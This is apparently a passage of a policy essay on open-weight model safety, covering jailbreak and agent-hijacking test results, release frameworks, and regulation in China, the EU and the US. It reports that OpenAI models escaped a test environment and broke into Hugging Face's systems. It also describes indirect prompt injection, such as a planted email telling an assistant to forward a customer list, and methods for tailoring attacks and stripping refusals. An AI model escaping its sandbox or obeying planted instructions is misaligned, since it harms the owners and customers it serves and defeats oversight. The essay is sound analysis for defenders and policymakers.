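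Removing a stripped copy can still be worthwhile if casual users don't search for another. In the example, the same improvement in jailbreak resistance is three times as valuable if their use of stripped copies stays at 20% instead of rising to 80%. A developer can't tell from its own tests how much harm its refusals will prevent, because that also depends on how other companies host the model and whether they distribute stripped copies.

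## Hijacked agents and applications built on open models

Most companies that run an open-weight model, for example to answer customers or sort email, want its safeguards to work. Attackers can't remove those safeguards, because the weights are on the company's machine and the attackers control only text that the model reads. Removing the safeguards from their own copy doesn't help them, since that copy has no access to the company's files, accounts or customers. Sending hostile text to the unmodified model is therefore the right test in this situation.

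### How an attacker hijacks an agent

Suppose the bookshop lets its assistant read the shop's email and send replies. The owner asks for a summary of new messages. One, from a stranger, looks like a publisher's catalogue but contains an instruction to forward the customer list to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the stranger has hijacked it. Researchers also call this indirect prompt injection.

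Agents can be hijacked because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email all reach the model as one input, as CAISI's *Technical Blog* on hijacking tests explains. The model therefore has no reliable way to tell which parts to follow and which only to read.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but the user of a hijacked agent has done nothing wrong and may never find out about the attack, which is the main point of *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). The hijacker's request may also look harmless. Forwarding a file or marking an email as read is a problem only because the owner didn't ask for it, so training a model to refuse questions about weapons may not help.

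A company also has to worry about its own customers using ordinary jailbreaks. A customer who persuades the bookshop's assistant to write a scam could have got the same text from a model stripped of its safeguards, so the public may be no worse off, but the shop will still be responsible for what its assistant wrote.

### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight.

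Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, compared with none for the leading American model (Daily Security Review, *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*).

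The gap was just as wide for jailbreaks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models answered 8%.

CAISI's summary has no separate figure for gpt-oss and doesn't specify whether the "frontier" models in the hijacking comparison included it. Ticong gives a range of 5% to 12% for the American models under public jailbreaks. If that range covers all four American models, gpt-oss resisted those jailbreaks about as well as the closed models, and DeepSeek's poor result came from how it trained its models rather than from publishing them.

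The comparison may have favoured the closed models. Ticong says CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, whereas outsiders normally use GPT-5 and Opus 4 through a service that can add filters. That would make it an unfair comparison of weights, but it is still roughly the comparison that matters to a company choosing between running DeepSeek itself and paying for GPT-5.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls CAISI's evaluation a political hit piece. He makes uncensored models himself, but some of his complaints are reasonable. CAISI tested no Llama or Mistral models, and outsiders can't repeat some of its tests because the benchmarks are private. The Commerce Secretary also presented the results as a victory for American AI over "adversary" AI. None of this shows that the measurements were wrong, and a later public contest also found DeepSeek V3.1 easy to hijack.

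### Ready-made attacks and tailored ones

A model can resist known attacks well and still be vulnerable to new ones. CAISI demonstrated this in January 2025 with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The testers used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters a planted instruction while doing an ordinary task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

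The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces that the testers hadn't used when writing the attacks, so an attacker may not need to know much about the company's set-up.

Repeating the attacks also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. This average combines tasks of very different severity, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, because a rare success at stealing files may matter much more than a frequent success at sending a harmless email.

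Open weights make this worse for the company. An attacker who knows which model the company uses can download it, test thousands of draft emails in private, and send only the one that works, so the company never sees the failed attempts. With a closed model, the attacker has to test drafts on a hosted service, where the host has at least some chance of noticing.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply showed no sign of it. Participants successfully attacked every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

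Both of those models are closed, so closed weights don't guarantee resistance. But the open-weight models were generally less resistant than the Claude and GPT models. Participants hijacked DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario where they tried to, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The low percentages also count every failed draft, so they can understate how reliably a finished attack works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had worked on Claude or GPT models worked on the same model again at least half the time. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. However, participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker usually wouldn't have.

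CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July, used both kinds of attack. CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, malicious task and route of attack, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted the tailored attacks for longer than the other open models did, but not for as long as the closed American models. The tailored test is weaker evidence than the test with public attacks because it covered only one malicious task and one route.

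CAISI tested the open models as a company hosting them itself would run them, without extra filters, and the closed models with their usual safeguards on. It warns that people who host an open model can get around the safeguards, but this hardly affects the hijacking results, because the host is the target of a hijacking attack.

CAISI's other work on Chinese open models provides less information about hijacking. Its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability, censorship and adoption, and its joint assessment with the UK of Kimi K3 covered only hacking ability.

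### Hijacking and jailbreak scores can disagree

For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the AI company Reflection tested 11 open-weight models, including its own model Beam, on two sets of simulated tasks. It planted one fixed message written to look as if it came from the user. It then repeated the test with a short standing instruction telling the agent to treat anything it read through its tools as information, not orders. The table shows how often the hijacking succeeded for six of the models.

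| Model | First set | First set, with instruction | Second set | Second set, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Without the instruction, the two models most vulnerable to the attack were American, and it almost never worked on several of the newest Chinese models. CAISI's 2025 comparison would suggest nearly the reverse, although that comparison used different attacks and mostly different models.

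The ranking also looks very different from a ranking by jailbreak resistance. Inkling did at least as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on both safety tests in Thinking Machines' comparison, yet Reflection's attack hijacked Inkling dozens of times as often as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the first set of tasks. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but a company that picks a model for its agents by jailbreak score could pick one that is easier to hijack.

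An agent can also get a low hijacking score because it often fails at the actions an attacker wants, such as sending an email. Nemotron 3 Ultra was hijacked in only 1.2% of attempts on the first set and 4.6% on the second, but it completed just 22% of the ordinary tasks in the second set even without an attack.

Reflection sells a competing model, and it ran all the others in its own software, so their scores might differ in other software. More importantly, it never adapted the attack to the model. The security company Gray Swan attacked Beam with an automated system that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely hijacked Beam, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. Kimi K3's scores of zero might also rise under that kind of attack.

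A customer can also manipulate a company's agent over a long conversation. Reflection simulated this with another AI model, which began with a legitimate request and then spent up to 15 turns steering the agent towards something harmful. DeepSeek V4 Flash went along with the harmful request in 52.7% of these conversations, gpt-oss-120b in 47.0%, and DeepSeek's next version, V4.1 Flash, in 4.4%. The models looked nearly equal when testers instead showed each one a single fixed moment at which it could take a harmful action. In that test, V4 Flash complied 0.6% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 0.9%.

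### Vulnerable users

Some users are at risk from a model's default behavior. A teenager in distress who asks a companion app about self-harm isn't going to look up a jailbreak or download a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. The risk depends on how the model answers the first plain question and how it behaves as the conversation goes on, so the success rate of the best known attack is almost irrelevant.

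Reflection's safety tests include conversations about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. Reflection counted a response to a harmful request as safe if the model declined or offered something more helpful, such as information about support.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful self-harm requests |
|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 88.3% |
| Beam | 86.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.8% |
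| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% |

These differences are large enough to affect which model a companion app should use. They probably exaggerate the danger of any single response, because Reflection counted every attempt to answer as a failure, even one that left out the harmful details.

Reflection's published figures are also not quite the right measurement for vulnerable users, because they combine direct requests with adversarial conversations, in which the user tries to work around the model's limits. About half the conversations in the tests were adversarial. It would be better to report the direct requests separately. The longer conversations also averaged only three turns, while someone may confide in a companion app for months.

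An attack success rate also counts a flat refusal as a complete success. But a bare refusal may be a bad answer to a person in crisis or to a legitimate but sensitive question. Across all harm categories, Beam answered 87.7% of clearly harmless requests but only 70.8% of harmless requests in a grey area. Reflection's child-safety testing included people who disclosed abuse and parents who wanted to recognise the signs of grooming, and a model that refused to help either group would look very safe on a jailbreak test.

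### What a deployer can change

The company that deploys a model can make it behave much better or much worse than the developer's score suggests. The company's own fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, as the harmless training described earlier did, but it can also strengthen them. According to Ticong, Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version of DeepSeek's R1 that, by Huawei's own account, blocks nearly all common threats.

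Smaller changes have less predictable effects. The full version of Beam handled 88.9% of harmful requests safely, and the most compressed version handled 88.5%. Giving it a search tool lowered the rate slightly, and hostile standing instructions seemed to lower it more. A company should test the version it will run, with the instructions and tools it will use.

Deployers also control access to the model, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that monitoring, filters and bans all require this control. Hartford advises application developers to test whatever model they choose and add a second model to screen both requests and answers.

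Reflection's short instruction shows that even a simple defence can help a lot. It also reversed the order of the two weakest models: on both sets of tasks, Inkling was easier to hijack than gpt-oss-120b without the instruction but harder to hijack with it. A company that compared the two without the instruction and then added it would have chosen gpt-oss-120b, which was by then the easier one to hijack.

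Dziemian and colleagues think training models to resist attacks is not enough, because some attacks worked on many models almost unchanged. They recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides on actions. If the bookshop's assistant can read email but can't send anything without the owner's approval, the stranger's message is much less dangerous, whichever model the shop uses.

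### Releasing a model and adopting one

A jailbreak result that shouldn't affect a developer's decision to publish a model's weights can easily change a company's decision to adopt the model. The developer can't take the weights back after publishing them, but the company can compare the model with others and replace it a month later.

Let $u$ be what a model is worth to a company in a year, $n$ the number of malicious messages its agent reads, $p$ the chance that each one succeeds, and $d$ the damage from a success. The company should choose the model with the highest

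$$V=u-n\,p\,d.$$

As an invented example, suppose model A is worth \$100,000 a year and model B is worth \$80,000. Suppose also that $n$ is 20, $d$ is \$20,000, and A is 12 times as easy to hijack as B.

| | Chance of hijacking per message | Expected damage | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no filter | 12% | $48,000 | $52,000 |
| B, no filter | 1% | $4,000 | $76,000 |
| A, filter stops 90% of successes | 1.2% | $4,800 | $95,200 |
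| B, filter stops 90% of successes | 0.1% | $400 | $79,600 |

The company should choose B if it has no filter and A if it has one, although A is still 12 times as easy to hijack. The headline ratio from the DeepSeek evaluation isn't enough to make this choice, because a company also needs the actual rates and some idea of how well its own defences work.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise describes such comparisons as help for people deciding which models to adopt for agents. Politicians have also used them for adoption decisions. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* reported that a Republican congressman hoped the DeepSeek evaluation would win support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices.

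Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues for turning test results into voluntary standards, which cloud companies and large buyers could adopt first and government contracts could later require. It also claims that no Chinese model would come close to passing. Given GLM-5.2's results in July, that looks too sweeping for hijacking, but the proposed standard would also cover jailbreaks, hidden backdoors and political bias. Cloud companies don't necessarily do this testing now. Microsoft says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, and leaves the assessment to the customer.

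A poor hijacking score is usually a reason for the developer to warn users, recommend defences or train the model further, but rarely a good reason to withhold the weights permanently. Withholding them protects companies only if they would otherwise have used the vulnerable model without adequate defences, and a clear warning might prevent that with far fewer drawbacks.

Releasing a corrected version also works better against hijacking than against misuse. Someone who wants a model for fraud will keep the old version if the new one refuses more often, while a company worried about hijacking has good reason to switch. Some companies will switch late or never hear about the new version, so it is still better to fix a known weakness before release.

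The case for delay is stronger when the people at risk don't choose the model. The bookshop's customers can't tell which model reads their emails, and a teenager can't check what a companion app runs on. A popular model with bad defaults could reach many such people through small companies that never test anything. By CAISI's count, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its first month, so the same weakness in gpt-oss would probably have affected far more applications.

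Small companies also depend on comparisons published by others. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If CAISI's public evaluations don't resume, companies will have to rely more on tests by developers such as Reflection, which have their own models to sell.

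## How developers and governments decide on releases

Jailbreak scores mostly make no difference under current release policies and laws. If two models have the same abilities, but one is easy to jailbreak and the other is hard, a developer can generally publish both or neither. Under several of these policies and laws, however, the score could affect the decision in borderline cases.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

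DeepSeek's December 2026 policy requires one approval to offer a model on the company's own servers and another to publish its weights. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that evaluators must answer three questions: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that type of release reduce the risk enough. The last answer can differ between the two types because a filter on DeepSeek's servers has no effect on a downloaded copy.

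DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company does not use overall benchmark rankings in this comparison. This makes sense because a model could trail its rivals on average and still lead them in hacking. According to ChinaTechNews, a top-tier result in any one area triggers the strictest conditions.

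| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights | Could a better jailbreak score help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment | Probably not |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Comparison with the company's red lines, measures to reduce risk, and approval by an ethics committee | Possibly, as evidence that the measures work |
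| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Approval by the committee and a documented safety margin below the red lines | Only if the committee counts refusals towards the margin |

DeepSeek turns off service-level safeguards, such as a server's filter, when it tests models it plans to open, but the refusals trained into the weights remain. Suppose the strongest open-weight model gets 50% on a hacking test, and DeepSeek's new model would get 60% if it attempted every task. If it refuses 30% of the tasks, its score is $0.7\times60\%=42\%$, which puts it in L1 instead of L2. Better refusal training would then make a more dangerous model easier to publish. DeepSeek can avoid this by removing the refusals before it compares the models.

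The question about inclination could cause a similar mistake. 刘 explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that tends to. This distinction is useful when the danger comes from the model's own conduct, but a malicious user can remove the refusals that make up a model's reluctance to help. A safety margin at L3 that relied on refusals would disappear as soon as somebody shared a copy of the model with them removed.

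The tiers also shift as other developers release models. If DeepSeek publishes an L2 model that becomes the strongest open-weight model, a slightly weaker model released later qualifies for L1. The later model may add little risk, but each such release allows L1 models to be more dangerous. The red lines don't shift this way, so they limit total risk better. However, the policy requires the extra red-line analysis only for models at L2 or above.

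DeepSeek's release decisions depend heavily on its ethics committee, which has at least seven members from management and from teams including safety, legal, models, product and operations. The committee can also invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that release them. If a model misses the standard, the company can delay the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous capability.

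ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. Each model card will list the risks evaluated and the reasons for release, but outsiders may be unable to tell how much credit the committee gave to refusals. 刘 adds that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep voluntary commitments that conflict with their commercial interests.

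### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai sorts models into three zones. A model is in the green zone if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and modified versions, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones. The developer can then publish the weights with ordinary precautions.

Let $V$ be the set containing the original model and every modified version that people could plausibly make, and let $R(v)$ be the risk from version $v$. The condition for the green zone is

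$$\max_{v\in V}R(v)\le R_{\text{acceptable}}.$$

Better refusals lower the risk from the original model, but $V$ also includes the copy with its refusals removed, which is usually more dangerous. The maximum risk across $V$ therefore stays the same, and the release decision is the same whether the original is easy or hard to jailbreak.

In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take extra measures. Tse and colleagues suggest releasing the model in stages, giving access to vetted researchers, or hosting it while the developer evaluates whether to release the weights. How much risk remains after a full release depends largely on whether further training can undo the safety training. If both imaginary models lose their refusals after a few steps of fine-tuning, the framework gives no reason to prefer the resistant one for full release. The jailbreak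 score can still matter while the developer hosts the model, because users can't yet modify the weights.

If a model crosses one of the framework's fixed limits, it falls in the red zone and the developer suspends its release. A good jailbreak score shouldn't change that decision. If people discover the danger only after release, the developer can't undo the release, and hosting platforms and other companies have to limit the damage.

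Developers choose a zone by weighing the model's capabilities, who could misuse it and where it will run against society's ability to absorb the harm. Tse and colleagues want a single judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. A single judgement allows for differences between threats, but two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. They also recommend stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because developers lose most of their controls once they release the weights. They advise developers to report wider uncertainty about the remaining risk.

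### What staging achieved for GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of matching the release channel to the risk. Z.ai staff helped write the framework, so the endorsement is not independent.

Z.ai completed its safety evaluations before it published the weights, but that doesn't mean the model passed them. A staged release protects people only if some result would make the developer stop before the last step, and a promise to stop is more credible if the developer announces that result in advance. If no result would stop the release, the earlier steps mainly give defenders a head start, which was two weeks in this case.

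Anthropic later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques. Z.ai had therefore either missed the weakness, which would be a failure of testing, or decided that it wasn't a reason to withhold the weights. That decision could be reasonable if Z.ai assumed that attackers would use copies with the safeguards removed, but Z.ai would then have had to justify the release by the model's abilities and what defenders could do in two weeks.

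### European rules

The European Union's AI Act does not forbid developers from publishing weights. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and excuse developers who use a free and open-source licence from some paperwork. Developers lose this exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

Developers of such models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are public. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, and the code lists jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples. Signatories must also consider how they will release the model.

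Under the code, a jailbreak score can be only part of the evidence for an open-weight model. No current defence would reliably stop a determined person from fine-tuning refusals away. A developer will therefore struggle to justify publishing the weights if the model needs refusals to keep the risk acceptable, and will have a much easier case if the model is safe without them. The code also lists initially withholding the weights as a possible safeguard.

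One company's release can reduce another company's duties. In an example safety framework, METR (2025) limits certain protections for unreleased weights, such as encryption, to models at least as capable as some open-weight model already available. There is little point in protecting a weaker model from theft when anyone can download a stronger one. But a careless release can then lower the standard for every developer whose models are less capable.

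The Act has less effect on people who remove refusals from models. Tse and colleagues note that someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a cut-off of one third of the computing used to train the original model. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so most people who do it would fall below the cut-off.

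### American rules

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The order alone therefore doesn't let the government block a release because of a bad jailbreak score. Early access could still be especially useful for open-weight models, because developers can act on test results only before they publish the weights.

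The government has used stronger powers against hosted models. Later in June, it issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that executives and experts, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the directive, arguing that other leading and open-source systems had similar cybersecurity abilities. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Anthropic could comply by switching off access, which it restored on 1 July, but a developer cannot switch off copies of weights it has already published.

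State laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. The Paypers reported in November that New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who will have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

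These laws let developers choose most of their own tests and limits. A jailbreak score could still matter legally in California, where the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If the framework promised not to publish a model with an attack success rate above 10%, the developer could be fined for publishing one with a rate of 15%, though it could have published the same model if it had made no such promise.

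Incident reporting works less well for open weights than for hosted models, even with a short deadline, because the developer may never hear about the incident. A host can search its records when it suspects misuse, while the publisher of a downloaded model usually learns about misuse only if a victim, researcher or police force discovers it.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3 set off a political dispute in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. The model beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding and cost roughly 40% less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). American companies were already using cheap Chinese models, and Kimi K3 gave them another reason to.

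Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (20 July 2026) reported that some officials wanted to restrict Chinese AI models. Officials had previously considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would stop American companies from dealing with them without a licence. They had also considered an official warning about Chinese AI laboratories, new supply-chain rules and an order making American hosts responsible for security. All four were stopped by colleagues who feared that regulation would slow innovation, some of whom had since left.

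The government soon shifted its case to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Moonshot denied it. Notebookcheck reported that Kratsios was by then explicitly defending open models, and that the government had issued no order, regulation or ban.

A better jailbreak score would probably not have helped Kimi K3 much in this dispute, because the accusation was about how Moonshot had trained the model and other objections were about its Chinese origin.

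Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists 25 original signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. By 2 August there were 235, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The letter argued that open models widen access and strengthen competition, and that relying only on closed models isn't inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse them too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, compared the dispute to early scepticism about open-source software (Fortune, 2026).

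The signatories also had money at stake. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that Nvidia sells chips to everyone, while Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build open models, so all four gain if open AI spreads. That is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

That month, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. The company then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how the model helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data elsewhere.

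Refusals harmed a defender in this incident. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. That counts against a model in a safety test but can make it more useful to someone investigating an attack. One incident can't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall, and a closed-model company could solve this problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version.

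Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights, Anthropic posted a response by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

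Amodei disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He worried especially about biology, where an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy. He thought testing should determine how much risk open models add.

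Critics doubted Amodei's motives. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed-model labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported this concern and a researcher's warning that losing access to Chinese models would damage research. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that Anthropic's proposals on distillation could remove Chinese competitors based on unproven accusations while sparing American open models. Amodei admits that a ban would protect his company from competition but says this has never been his goal.

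The critics have a fair point about distillation, which is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. The case for testing is stronger and doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* also supports testing, by proposing to let any model onto the American market once it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. China already requires developers to pass its own content checks before offering models to the public.

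Conditions on market access affect law-abiding companies, but criminals can still download the weights from abroad. Amodei sees the same weakness in bans and therefore says that testing would have to be global, with China's cooperation. Uren suspects that Beijing has its own reasons to be wary, because increasingly powerful models with easily removed safeguards could cause disorder in China too. He cites reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new models.

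A mandatory test would be most useful if it measured a stripped copy, and the two imaginary models would then get the same result.

### Testing whether refusals can be removed

Tse and colleagues propose that developers attack their own safeguards before release. Evaluators would need full access to the weights. They would try fine-tuning, steering and editing the model, and would also test whether the safeguards still work after changes that people make for ordinary reasons, such as compressing a model or merging it with another.

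A developer should test what a model can do with its refusals removed before testing how long the refusals last. The second test matters to the release decision only if the model is dangerous without its refusals.

Even then, a pass might not be convincing, because very few safeguards have survived serious attacks. Suppose that 2% of safeguards would really hold, that the test passes all of those, and that it also wrongly passes 5% of the rest. The chance that a safeguard holds, given that it passed, is

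$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.98\times0.05}\approx0.29.$$

About seven in ten passes would be false. These numbers are invented, but the failures of TAR and RepNoise show that false passes do happen. A false pass would do more harm than no test if it led a developer to publish a model it would otherwise have withheld.

Cutting the false-pass rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise the 29% to about 95%. To come close to that, a testing body would need independent attackers with time to try new methods. It could save money by trying ordinary jailbreaks first, since a model that fails them doesn't need the more expensive tests.

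A durability test may still be worth running when the developer doesn't expect the model to pass. It can show which ordinary changes to the model weaken its refusals, so the developer can warn companies that plan to adapt it.

Modular training might eventually give developers a better safeguard to test. Amodei mentions research on it by AE Studio and Anthropic, and Tse and colleagues describe similar work that confines selected abilities to parts of a model that the developer can leave out of the release. If this works, the released model would have no dangerous ability for a jailbreak to reach, though evaluators would still have to check how easily fine-tuning restores it. Tse and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated the method only at small scale.

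### Duties for hosting providers

Governments can regulate companies that host a model even after its weights are public. The White House considered and dropped an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. No host can honestly guarantee that nobody will jailbreak or hijack a model. Many hosts would have stopped offering Chinese models, so the order could have worked much like a ban.

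A more workable rule would require hosts to test each model with their own filters running, watch for abuse and act on what they find. The jailbreak score would then affect the cost of hosting. Suppose regulators allowed harmful answers to 2% of a standard set of attacks. A host would need a filter that stops 95% of harmful answers if its model gives them to 40% of the attacks, but only 80% if its model gives them to 10%. The developer could publish either model, but hosts would have good reason to prefer the second.

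*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the earlier Just Security proposal for voluntary standards, would give jailbreak scores a more direct role. The Commerce Department could later use test results to support barring American firms from hosting particular Chinese models. The department has already used the same powers against Kaspersky's antivirus software and Chinese connected vehicles. The article estimates that a robust testing programme would cost $60 million a year.

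Of these proposals, this one comes closest to letting a jailbreak score decide whether people can use a model. That is reasonable for a company that needs protection from hijacking, but it does little against someone who runs a copy at home with the safeguards removed. The score also depends partly on the host's filter, so a regulator that tested the model without that filter might ban a service that was safe in practice. A rule that covered only Chinese models would miss American models with the same weakness.

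Other hosts would remain beyond regulators' reach because they operate abroad or ignore the law. Tse and colleagues add that nobody has settled who is responsible when people modify an open-weight model to cause harm. But a host that sells access to a model with its safeguards removed has made a deliberate choice, so it is a clearer target for regulators than the developer who published the original.

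Developers can also place duties on hosts through a licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. The licence doesn't specify the agreement's terms, but Moonshot could use the agreement to require filters and abuse monitoring. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which lets hosts do almost anything with a model, so it has no similar way to make them add safeguards.
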